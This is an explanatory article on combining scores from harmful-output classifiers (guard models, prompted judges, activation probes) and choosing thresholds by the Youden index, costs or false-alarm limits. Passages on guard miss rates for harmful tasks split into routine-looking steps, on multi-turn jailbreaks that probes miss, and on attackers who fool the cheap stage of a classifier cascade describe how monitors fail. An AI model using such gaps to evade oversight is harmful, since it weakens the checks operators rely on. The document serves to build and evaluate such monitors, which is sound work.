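# Combining several harmful-output classifiers into one score: Youden thresholds, linear and nonlinear combination, and the labels they need

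## How classifiers score outputs for harm, and what combining them means

A harmful-output classifier is a program that estimates whether a language model's output is harmful. Harmful outputs include a recipe for a nerve agent or a command that wipes a company's database. Companies that run language models use these classifiers to block a dangerous answer, cut it off partway, or send it to a person for review. The estimate is often a number called the harm score, and a higher score means that harm is more likely. An operator who runs several classifiers on the same output has to use all their scores to decide whether to flag the output or let it pass. Doctors face the same problem when a patient has taken two blood tests for one disease, and much of the vocabulary comes from medical testing.

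### Guard models, judges and probes

Operators mostly use three kinds of classifier, which arrive at their scores in different ways.

A guard model is a language model, usually a small one, that its developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for the single job of moderation. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a typical one. Their guard receives a text together with a yes/no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. For every word that could come next, a language model computes a raw value called a logit. If y is the logit for "yes" and n the logit for "no", the harm score is

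s = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n)),

which lies between 0 and 1. The developers then cut the score at 0.5 to get a verdict.

Of the eleven guards that Calvi and colleagues list, three return a score and eight return a label, two of them with written reasoning. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of guards that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The operator counts controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, so the three labels work like a very coarse score with two possible thresholds.

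Other guards give many scores per output. HaloGuard 2.0 (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) computes a probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, so that an operator can stop the response while the model is still writing it. The developers turn a few hundred token scores into one verdict with a rule that flags the response as soon as one token reaches 0.975 or two tokens in a row reach 0.70.

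The second kind of classifier is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model given written instructions to look for harm. It needs no special training, and the operator can choose the form of its answer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, ask their judges for a whole number from 0 to 100. Many texts receive the same number, so lowering the threshold by one step can add more false alarms than the operator wanted. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take only a yes-or-no decision from their judge, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead use the probability that the judge gives to the answer "harmful" as the score.

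A probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed the activations, running a probe takes very little extra computation. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 parameters, compared with billions in a typical guard model, and gives a score between 0 and 1 at every token.

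### Why operators run more than one

Single classifiers miss a lot. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, assembled 2,653 harmful tasks for computer-use agents, which are language models that can operate a terminal, edit files and browse the web. Each task breaks a harmful goal into steps that look like routine work. The researchers gave four guard models the first step, then the first two, and so on up to the complete list. On the first step alone, no guard flagged even 5% of the tasks. With all steps shown, the results were still poor:

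| Guard model | Tasks flagged with all steps shown |
|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 16.21% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 15.30% |

The largest Qwen3Guard has more than ten times the parameters of the smallest but does no better, so Feng and colleagues infer that the training data is the bottleneck. However, the percentages are scores on task instructions alone, not on what an agent wrote or did in response, so they are not detection rates for harmful outputs. The table also includes no harmless tasks, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored highest.

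A classifier meant to judge outputs can learn to judge the prompt instead. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. An early version of their guard flagged the harmful response and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. It usually flagged both or neither, as one would expect if it had learned to react to the prompt. Further training on matched pairs partly fixed this.

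Running several classifiers helps only if they don't all fail on the same texts, and there is decent evidence that they don't. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with a judge based on the language model Kimi K3, on long transcripts of agents at work. With thresholds set so that each classifier would flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the judge caught 72.7%. Part of that gap may come from the labels, since the same annotation procedure produced both the probe's training data and the test answers. On short, isolated requests, however, all three judges in the study did slightly better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

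Kramár and colleagues found a similar crossover on cyberattack prompts. Their preferred probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), while a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26.3% and the judge 13.5%. The two classifiers seem to pick up on different things, because a difference in strictness alone would make the same classifier miss more in both cases.

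The other reason is that screening is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues note that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% to the cost of running it. A cheap classifier can instead check everything and pass only the suspicious cases to an expensive one. In their experiments with prompts about biological weapons, this cut the cost of screening more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. Sometimes the pair did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, which surprised them a little. They explain that the two classifiers make different mistakes, so the first removes many texts that the second would have wrongly flagged. They add that an attacker who learns to fool the cheap classifier also avoids the expensive one.

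### Counting errors

Lenin and colleagues tested the released version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 12,347 actual model responses from six public benchmarks. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,820 | 910 | 5,730 |
| Not flagged | 1,170 | 5,450 | 6,620 |
| All | 5,990 | 6,360 | 12,350 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags, here 4,820 out of 5,990, or 80.5%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the classifier flags, 910 out of 6,360, or 14.3%. Medical papers tend to report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, 4,820 out of 5,730, or 84.1%.

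Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful. The base rate in this test set is 48.5%, far higher than an operator would expect from ordinary users. If only 100 out of 10,000 outputs were harmful and the classifier kept the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, it would flag about 80 harmful outputs and about 1,420 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 84% to about 5%. The real drop would probably be smaller, because everyday traffic contains fewer harmless texts that look dangerous than benchmarks do, where such texts are included deliberately. At the same 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions.

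The likelihood ratio of a result says how many times more probable that result is for a harmful output than for a harmless one. For a flag from HaloGuard 2.0 it is 80.5 divided by 14.3, or about 5.6. To use it, start from the odds of harm before looking at the result and multiply. In the test set those odds are 5,990 to 6,360, or 0.94. Multiplying by 5.6 gives about 5.3, which matches the 4,820 harmful and 910 harmless outputs among the flags. The same definition covers exact scores and sets of scores. If one classifier gives an output 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, the likelihood ratio of that pair is the probability of seeing those two scores together on a harmful output, divided by the probability of seeing them together on a harmless one. (For scores that vary continuously, probability densities take the place of probabilities.)

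All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, the score at or above which the operator flags an output. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests at two thresholds. The higher threshold gave a sensitivity of 67.6% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%, and the lower one gave 78.7% and 5.7%. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing produces a diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right, and a better classifier's curve bends towards the top left. The curve doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing classifiers, but a classifier with an excellent curve can still have very low precision when harmful outputs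 are rare.

### Two choices: the function and the threshold

An operator with several harm scores s₁, s₂, …, sₖ for the same output chooses a function g that combines them into one score, g(s₁, …, sₖ), and a threshold t. The operator flags the output if the combined score is at least t.

Changing the threshold on a combined score moves the operator along a fixed ROC curve, trading missed harm against false alarms. Changing the function that combines the classifiers' scores can produce a different curve, and a better function catches more harm at the same false-positive rate. No threshold can make up for a function that ranks harmless outputs above harmful ones. Even with an excellent combined score, a badly placed threshold can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms or let nearly everything through. A common rule is to choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity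 minus the false-positive rate.

The simplest combining function is a linear combination, a weighted sum such as 0.7s₁ + 0.3s₂. All others are nonlinear, including products, squares and curved rules built from kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two sets of scores are. Running a cheap classifier first and an expensive one only when needed is also a nonlinear combination, though operators do it to save money. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and run the judge for scores in between, which gives the combining function sharp steps. In their tests the judge ran on about 8% of cases, and the pair had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

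A weighted sum assumes that the scores are in comparable units, and often they are not. One classifier may run from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, which is easy to fix. It is harder to notice when a 0.9 from one guard means something quite different from a 0.9 from another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard called LLaDA-Guard, reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right) of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard. Poor calibration matters less when a classifier is used alone. If its scores are all too high but still in the right order, the ROC curve stays the same and the operator only has to move the threshold. When the operator adds two scores, a distortion in one changes how much it counts in the sum, and therefore how the outputs are ranked.

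### Raising alarms and measuring rates

Besides flagging individual outputs, classifiers can measure how often a model misbehaves, in which case no single verdict matters much. Feng and colleagues use them for both. Their guard models act as filters that could stop a task before it starts. Separately, they use a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash to classify the full record of an agent's actions as harmful or not and to rate the severity from 0 to 10. They then report the share of records judged harmful, for example 73.63% for the coding agent Claude Code running on Qwen3-Coder.

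A classifier can be used to measure the rate of harmful outputs or to raise alarms about individual ones, and the two uses tolerate different errors. In the HaloGuard 2.0 counts, the guard flagged 46.4% of responses, and 48.5% were harmful. The measured rate was quite close even though 2,080 individual verdicts were wrong, because the missed harm and the false alarms nearly cancelled out. They did so because of the base rate. In the case with 100 harmful outputs in 10,000, the same guard would flag about 15% of outputs, though only 1% are harmful. Anyone measuring a low rate therefore has to correct for the classifier's errors, while an operator who wants alarms has to accept them.

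### A running example

This made-up example compares rules for combining two classifiers that score every output. On harmless outputs, each classifier's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On harmful outputs, the mean is 2.12 and the standard deviation is still 1. Real harm scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be exactly normal, but the log-odds of a score s, log(s/(1 − s)), are unbounded and might be close to normal.

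The two classifiers' errors are independent. Among harmless outputs, a high score from one classifier does not make a high score from the other more likely, and the same is true among harmful outputs.

The operator adds the two scores. The sum has mean 0 for harmless outputs and mean 2.12 + 2.12 = 4.24 for harmful ones. Because the scores are independent, their variances add, so the sum has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. Dividing the sum by √2 brings the standard deviation back to 1 and gives a combined score with mean 0 for harmless outputs and mean 3 for harmful ones. The combined score therefore separates the two groups by 3 standard deviations, compared with 2.12 for each classifier alone. The gain would be smaller if the classifiers' errors tended to coincide.

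The operator runs both classifiers on one million outputs, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. This base rate of 0.01% is also invented, but developers do expect harm to be rare. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. The operator does not know which 100 outputs are harmful and has to choose a threshold for the combined score.

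## The case for choosing the threshold by the Youden index

An operator who has settled on a combined score still needs a threshold. The Youden rule picks the threshold t that maximises

J(t) = sensitivity(t) − false-positive rate(t).

Many papers write the same quantity as sensitivity + specificity − 1. A classifier that flags everything, nothing or a random selection has a J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. In the counts above, HaloGuard 2.0 has a J of 0.805 − 0.143 = 0.66. The rule appeals to people because it requires no estimate of the base rate and gives harmful and harmless outputs equal weight, however many there are of each.

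### From tornado forecasts to medical tests

The formula for the Youden index is older than its name. In 1884 John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) gives the totals from which the counts below are derived.

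| | Tornado | No tornado | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Not forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| All | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Critics quickly pointed out that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Accuracy has the same problem as a measure of harm classifiers. In the running example, a classifier that flags nothing is right about 99.99% of outputs.

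Later that year the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a better measure in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, published in *Science*. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which Finley had wrongly forecast one. Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Never forecasting a tornado scores 0.

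Ebert and Milne show that the result is also a measure of skill. A hundred random tornado forecasts would have hit about 1.8 tornadoes, so Finley's 28 hits were 26.2 more than chance. A perfect forecaster would have made 51 forecasts and hit all 51 tornadoes, 50.1 more than the roughly 0.9 expected by chance. Dividing 26.2 by 50.1 gives 0.523 again. They argue that Peirce's measure is the only skill score in the literature that is adequate for rare and severe events.

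The same table also shows why someone might disagree. Of Finley's 100 tornado warnings, 72 were false, but together they lowered the score by less than 0.03. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, attributes this to the huge number of correct "no" forecasts, which bring the score close to sensitivity alone when events are rare.

The index's modern name comes from medicine. In *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, Youden (1950) wanted an objective way to rate tests and to decide whether two of them really differ in how well they tell sick people from healthy ones. An operator can also use the same formula to choose a threshold, by computing J at every possible threshold and keeping the one with the highest J.

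### Where the index is largest

Let f₁ be the density of scores among harmful outputs and f₀ the density among harmless ones. The height of a density at a given score shows how common nearby scores are within that group.

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold from t by a tiny amount d. The outputs with scores in that narrow band now count as flagged. Sensitivity rises by about f₁(t) × d and the false-positive rate rises by about f₀(t) × d, so J changes by

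[f₁(t) − f₀(t)] × d.

Lowering the threshold t increases J while harmful outputs have the higher density at t, and reduces J once harmless outputs do. J is therefore largest at a score where the two densities are equal, which means the likelihood ratio f₁(t)/f₀(t) is 1.

J is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains that the slope of the curve at any threshold is the likelihood ratio there. J is largest where the curve runs parallel to the diagonal, so the slope and the likelihood ratio are both 1 at that threshold.

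A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds of harm unchanged, so an output exactly at the threshold has a probability of harm equal to the base rate. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the Youden rule flags every output whose probability of harm is above the base rate. The probability at which outputs are flagged therefore depends only on the base rate, and Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that the rule thereby fixes the relative weight of the two kinds of error without the operator's input.

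In the running example, the combined score's two bell curves are centred on 0 and 3 and cross halfway between, so the Youden threshold is 1.5. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.933, and J is 0.866. Combining the scores raises J considerably, since with one classifier alone the curves would cross at 1.06 and J would be 0.711. An output that scores exactly 1.5 still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

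### Several scores at once

The argument also works before anyone has combined the scores. Take two invented guards that return only "flag" or "pass". Each flags 80% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Every output then falls into one of four groups:

| Result | Share of harmful outputs | Share of harmless outputs | Likelihood ratio | Change in J if flagged |
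|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 0.64 | 0.01 | 64 | +0.63 |
| Only the first flags | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.8 | +0.07 |
| Only the second flags | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.8 | +0.07 |
| Neither flags | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.77 |

J is the sum of the last column over the groups that the operator flags. It is largest when the operator flags every group with a positive entry and no others. Here that means flagging an output if either guard flags it, which gives a J of 0.77. Requiring both guards to agree would give 0.63, and using one guard alone gives 0.70.

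With continuous scores, each possible set of scores s = (s₁, …, sₖ) takes the place of a row in the table. Flagging it adds f₁(s) − f₀(s) to J, so the best rule flags every point where the likelihood ratio is at least 1. The J of that rule is

J* = ∫ max(f₁(s) − f₀(s), 0) ds = ½ ∫ |f₁(s) − f₀(s)| ds.

The two integrals are equal because both densities have a total area of 1, so the area between the curves where f₁ is above f₀ must equal the area between them where f₁ is below f₀. (In the table, 0.63 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.77.) This quantity is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. No combining function or threshold can reach a higher J from the same scores.

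Xu, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Flexible combination of multiple diagnostic biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*, start from the same idea and define the index for several medical tests as the maximum of sensitivity + specificity − 1 over all combining functions and cut-offs together. They show that the best rule diagnoses disease when the patient's probability of disease, given all the test results, is above the share of people who have the disease. Any increasing function of the likelihood ratio can serve as the combined score, and the obvious choice is the ratio itself, with a threshold of 1.

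### When one threshold is not enough

A single threshold on a score is the best rule only if the outputs with a likelihood ratio of at least 1 are exactly those that score above some cutoff. This is true if the ratio rises with the score, but the ratio doesn't always do so.

Xu and colleagues give an example in which healthy people's results are more spread out than sick people's. In a simpler version with one score, harmful outputs' scores have mean 1 and variance 1, and harmless outputs' scores have mean 0 and variance 2. The likelihood ratio is then at least 1 only for scores between about 0.16 and 3.84. An output scoring above 3.84 is more likely than average to be harmless, because harmless outputs' scores are more spread out. The best rule therefore flags the middle range but does not flag the highest scores.

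Almost no outputs score that high. A single threshold at 0.16 gives a J of 0.345, and adding the upper limit raises it only to 0.346.

The loss is larger if many harmless outputs get the highest scores. Suppose 10% of harmful outputs have low scores, 70% have middling scores and 20% have high scores, while 60% of harmless outputs have low scores, 10% have middling scores and 30% have high scores. The best single threshold flags the middling and high scores, which gives J = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Flagging only the middling scores gives J = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. An operator who finds a pattern like this can replace each score with an estimate of its likelihood ratio and set the threshold on that, but estimating the ratio requires enough labelled outputs at every score level.

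### The rule in use

Some developers of safety tools use the Youden rule. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers for toxic text, each starting from a different language model. They set each classifier's threshold by the Youden index on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records, and called the result the optimal threshold. The false-positive rates and J values below follow from the accuracy and recall they report.

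| Starting model | Youden threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 0.97 |

The thresholds are far apart, so a fixed cut at 0.5 would have suited some classifiers better than others. The researchers also tried the highest threshold that still caught all 100 harmful records. For Llama-3.1-8B this was the same as the Youden threshold, but it raised the false-positive rate to 59% for BERT and 83% for GPT-2. The Youden rule avoids such extremes because it allows a few misses when a higher threshold prevents many false alarms.

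The Youden index doesn't hold the false-positive rate to any particular level, though, and here the rate ranges from 3% to 25%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen and tested on the same 200 records.

The Youden threshold can be stricter than a threshold chosen for a low false-positive rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), on recognising text written by language models, compares it with a threshold that aims for a false-positive rate of 1%. On text from Google's PaLM, the Youden threshold was stricter than it needed to be and caught less of the text than the other threshold, which caught 92.1%. This can happen when a classifier separates the two groups very well. With two bell curves of equal width, as in the running example, the false-positive rate at the Youden threshold drops below 1% once the means are more than about 4.7 standard deviations apart.

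Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, chose the Youden index (J) to set the threshold for detecting image classifiers that someone had secretly trained to respond to certain inputs. They wanted a measure that works when one group is much larger than the other, and J counts the harmless cases that a detector correctly leaves alone, which the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, ignores. In a small sample, a range of thresholds can share the highest J, so they take the midpoint of the range, or the highest midpoint if there are several ranges.

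### Comparing models

The strongest modern argument for J is about measuring how often models produce harmful outputs. In *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) ask which judge a developer should use to compare several models by that rate. The judge labels each model's outputs, and the developer compares the shares labeled harmful.

Let x be the true share of harmful outputs. The judge labels as harmful a share

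y = sensitivity × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x).

If the true shares for two models differ by Δx, subtracting one such equation from the other gives

Δy = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × Δx = J × Δx.

A judge with a J of 0.6 therefore shrinks a true difference of 5 percentage points to a measured difference of 3 points. A higher J preserves more of the difference, so Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest J and setting its threshold to maximize J on separate labelled data. They prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because its scale is familiar, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

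Their main example has two judges, which they tested on 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of them violations of a safety policy.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 133 | 69 |
| Harmless outputs passed | 784 | 848 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

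Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, while judge A scores higher on J and balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the right choice and that the developer would have chosen the wrong judge by relying on the usual metrics.

They also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. Every judge estimated the harm rate of every model, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Selecting the judge with the highest balanced accuracy on a separate labelled set found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. When selection by balanced accuracy missed the best judge, the chosen judge also fell short of it by less than with the other two metrics.

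However, the simulation was unlike most safety monitoring. The true harm rates ranged evenly from 1% to 50%, so the average model produced harmful output about a quarter of the time. Each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate were random numbers between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. A metric can do well in this simulation just by avoiding terrible judges, but a developer choosing between two decent judges needs a metric that can also tell which is better. A further test made harm as rare as 0.5% in the labelled set used to choose the judge, but the models being compared were as harmful as before.

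### Signal and noise

Preserving more of a difference does not necessarily make it easier to detect. The measured rates also vary by chance because each comes from a limited number of outputs, and a judge with more false positives increases this variation.

Suppose a judge labels n outputs from each of two models with similar harm rates, and flags a share p of them. The chance variation in each measured share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and for the difference between two shares it is √2 times that. Dividing the measured difference, J × Δx, by its noise gives

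Δx × √(n/2) × J / √(p(1 − p)).

Only the last factor, J / √(p(1 − p)), depends on the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square of this factor is the amount of information each judged output carries about the true rate when the judge's error rates are known. Correcting the measured rate afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by J, which restores the true size of the difference but magnifies the noise by the same factor.

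Collot and colleagues do not compute this factor, but their published counts are enough to do so. Judge A flagged 196 of the 1,000 outputs, so its noise term is √(0.196 × 0.804) = 0.397, and 0.614/0.397 = 1.55. Judge B flagged 116, so its noise term is √(0.116 × 0.884) = 0.320, and 0.491/0.320 = 1.53. The two judges are practically equal, despite the large gap in J. Keeping their error rates fixed and changing the true harm rate gives the following values:

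| True harm rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 8.3% | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 1% | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| Close to 0 | 1.74 | 1.86 |

Judge B, despite its lower J, performs better when fewer than about 7% of outputs are harmful. When harm is very rare, nearly all flagged outputs are false positives, and B produces about half as many of those as A. B's advantage is modest, since A would need only about 14% more outputs to detect the same difference. With only 83 violations in the labelled set, each judge's sensitivity is uncertain by about ±5 percentage points, so these counts don't establish which judge is better or support the claim that A is clearly the right choice.

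J does worse in the paper's second example, where 20% of outputs are harmful. Judge A catches 25% of them with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and judge B catches 20% with no false positives. J is higher for A (0.225) than for B (0.200), but the same calculation gives 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B. A would therefore need about a third more outputs to do the same job, even though harm is not rare here.

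For thresholds the difference can be much bigger. In the running example, with 100 harmful outputs in a million, the Youden threshold of 1.5 gives a factor of 3.5. A threshold of 3 catches only half of the harmful outputs, but it flags just 0.13% of the harmless ones, and the factor rises to 13.3. Comparing two models at that threshold would take about one fifteenth as many outputs. Real scores may not follow bell curves that far out, so the exact reduction is uncertain, but 1.5 seems unlikely to be the better threshold for this purpose.

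All of this assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on both models. Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation, since judges sometimes favour text from models related to them. When harm is rare, even a small difference in error rates matters. If judge A's false-positive rate were 15.1% on one model and 14.5% on the other, this would look the same as a one-percentage-point difference in real harm.

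### Doing without the base rate

A defender of J can reply that these calculations depend on the harm rate, which is often unknown. It may be 1 output in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The operator can estimate J without knowing the rate, by measuring sensitivity on a set of harmful outputs and the false-positive rate on a set of harmless ones. The two sets can be in any proportion, provided that the labels are right and the examples resemble real use. In the running example, the Youden threshold is 1.5 whether 100 or 10,000 of the million outputs are harmful. Accuracy, precision and F1 all change with the proportion of harmful outputs, so two teams testing the same judge on different sets could disagree about how good it is.

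Because J doesn't depend on the base rate, it is a better default than accuracy or F1 when a developer needs one judge for many benchmarks with different harm rates. This helps less with the signal-to-noise problem, because that calculation doesn't need the base rate either. It needs J and p, the share of outputs that the judge flags. The operator can measure p by running the judge on ordinary traffic, without labelling anything.

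## The case for setting the threshold by a false-alarm limit or by costs

Critics object to the Youden threshold mainly because it does not depend on the base rate. Every false alarm and every miss has consequences for the operator, and the number of each depends on the base rate. The critics want the operator to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, or how many false alarms are acceptable, and to set the threshold accordingly.

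### The cost rule

Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and π the base rate. M is how much worse it is to let a harmful output through than to flag it, and F is how much worse it is to flag a harmless output than to let it through. The operator should flag an output when

P(harmful) × M ≥ P(harmless) × F,

where both probabilities take the output's scores into account. Dividing both sides by P(harmless) × M leaves the odds of harm on the left and F/M on the right. The odds of harm are the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π), so the rule becomes: flag when

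likelihood ratio ≥ (F × (1 − π)) / (M × π).

The Youden rule sets the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 1, so it agrees with the cost-based rule exactly when M/F = (1 − π)/π. Here π is the base rate of harmful outputs, and M/F is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the Youden threshold is right only if a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

Smits derives the same result for medical tests. J weighs the two error rates equally, so a missed patient counts the same as a false alarm only if half the population is ill. If a quarter are ill, a missed patient counts as much as three false alarms, and if three quarters are ill, only a third as much as one false alarm. J would therefore weigh a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men, and Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist doing so. Youden's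 paper nonetheless describes J as treating the two errors as equally undesirable, and people still describe it that way. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, for example, says that J gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, though it adds that J rarely fits real clinical needs.

The cost rule also determines how to combine the two yes/no guards from the previous section. Outputs that both guards flag have a likelihood ratio of 64, and outputs that only one flags have a ratio of 1.8. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an output that both guards flag should be flagged if a miss costs at least 156 times as much as a false alarm. A flag from only one guard is enough if a miss costs at least about 5,600 times as much. If the cost ratio is between those two values, the operator should require both guards to agree,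 even though accepting a flag from either one gives a higher J.

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to release a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Clean test results must then shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes at least 915 tests if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

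### The running example at five thresholds

In the running example, the likelihood ratio at a combined score of t is exp(3t − 4.5), so the threshold for a required likelihood ratio Λ is 1.5 + ln(Λ)/3. The table applies this formula to the million outputs, 100 of which are harmful. The last column gives the value of M/F at which each threshold is best.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Threshold | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Precision | J | Implied M/F |
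|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden index | 1.50 | 93 | 66,800 | 0.14% | 0.87 | 9,999 |
| A miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 2.27 | 77 | 11,700 | 0.65% | 0.76 | 1,000 |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 3.09 | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 0.46 | 85 |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 3.72 | 24 | 100 | 19% | 0.24 | 13 |
| A miss costs one false alarm | 4.57 | 6 | 2 | 70% | 0.06 | 1 |

If a person needs one minute to check each flag, the Youden threshold creates about 1,100 hours of work and the 0.1% limit about 17 hours. The limit lets through more than half of the harmful outputs, and its J is 0.46, compared with 0.87 for the Youden threshold. It is still the best threshold for an operator who thinks a miss is about 85 times as bad as a false alarm.

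Either threshold can be a bad choice, depending on the operator's costs. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the total cost, measured in false alarms, is about 73,500 at the Youden threshold, 54,600 at the 0.1% limit, and 34,900 at the threshold of 2.27. A false-alarm limit can be too strict, so it isn't automatically better than the Youden rule. An operator who adopts 0.1% because it is a round number has also chosen a cost ratio without thinking about it.

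### False-alarm limits and the Neyman-Pearson lemma

Many operators can't quantify the harm of a miss, but they know roughly how many flags their reviewers can handle or how often they can interrupt harmless users. They can set a false-alarm limit and catch as much harm as possible within it, without estimating the base rate or the costs. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator collects harmless outputs and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of them reach. Harmless outputs are easy to find when harm is very rare, because they make up almost all ordinary traffic.

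The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, identifies the best way to use several scores under a false-alarm limit. Among all rules with the same rate of one kind of error, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the lowest rate of the other kind. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) states the lemma in this form and applies it to classifiers that may decline to answer. In harm monitoring, the lemma means that no other rule based on the same scores catches more harm at the same false-positive rate than a threshold on their likelihood ratio.

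The proof is short. Let rule A flag every output whose likelihood ratio is at least c, and let rule B be any other rule whose false-positive rate is no higher. As before, f₁ and f₀ are the densities of scores among harmful and harmless outputs. Wherever A flags and B does not, f₁ is at least c × f₀. Wherever B flags and A does not, f₁ is less than c × f₀. Adding up over all possible scores gives

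sensitivity of A − sensitivity of B ≥ c × (false-positive rate of A − false-positive rate of B).

The right-hand side is zero or more, so A catches at least as much harm as B.

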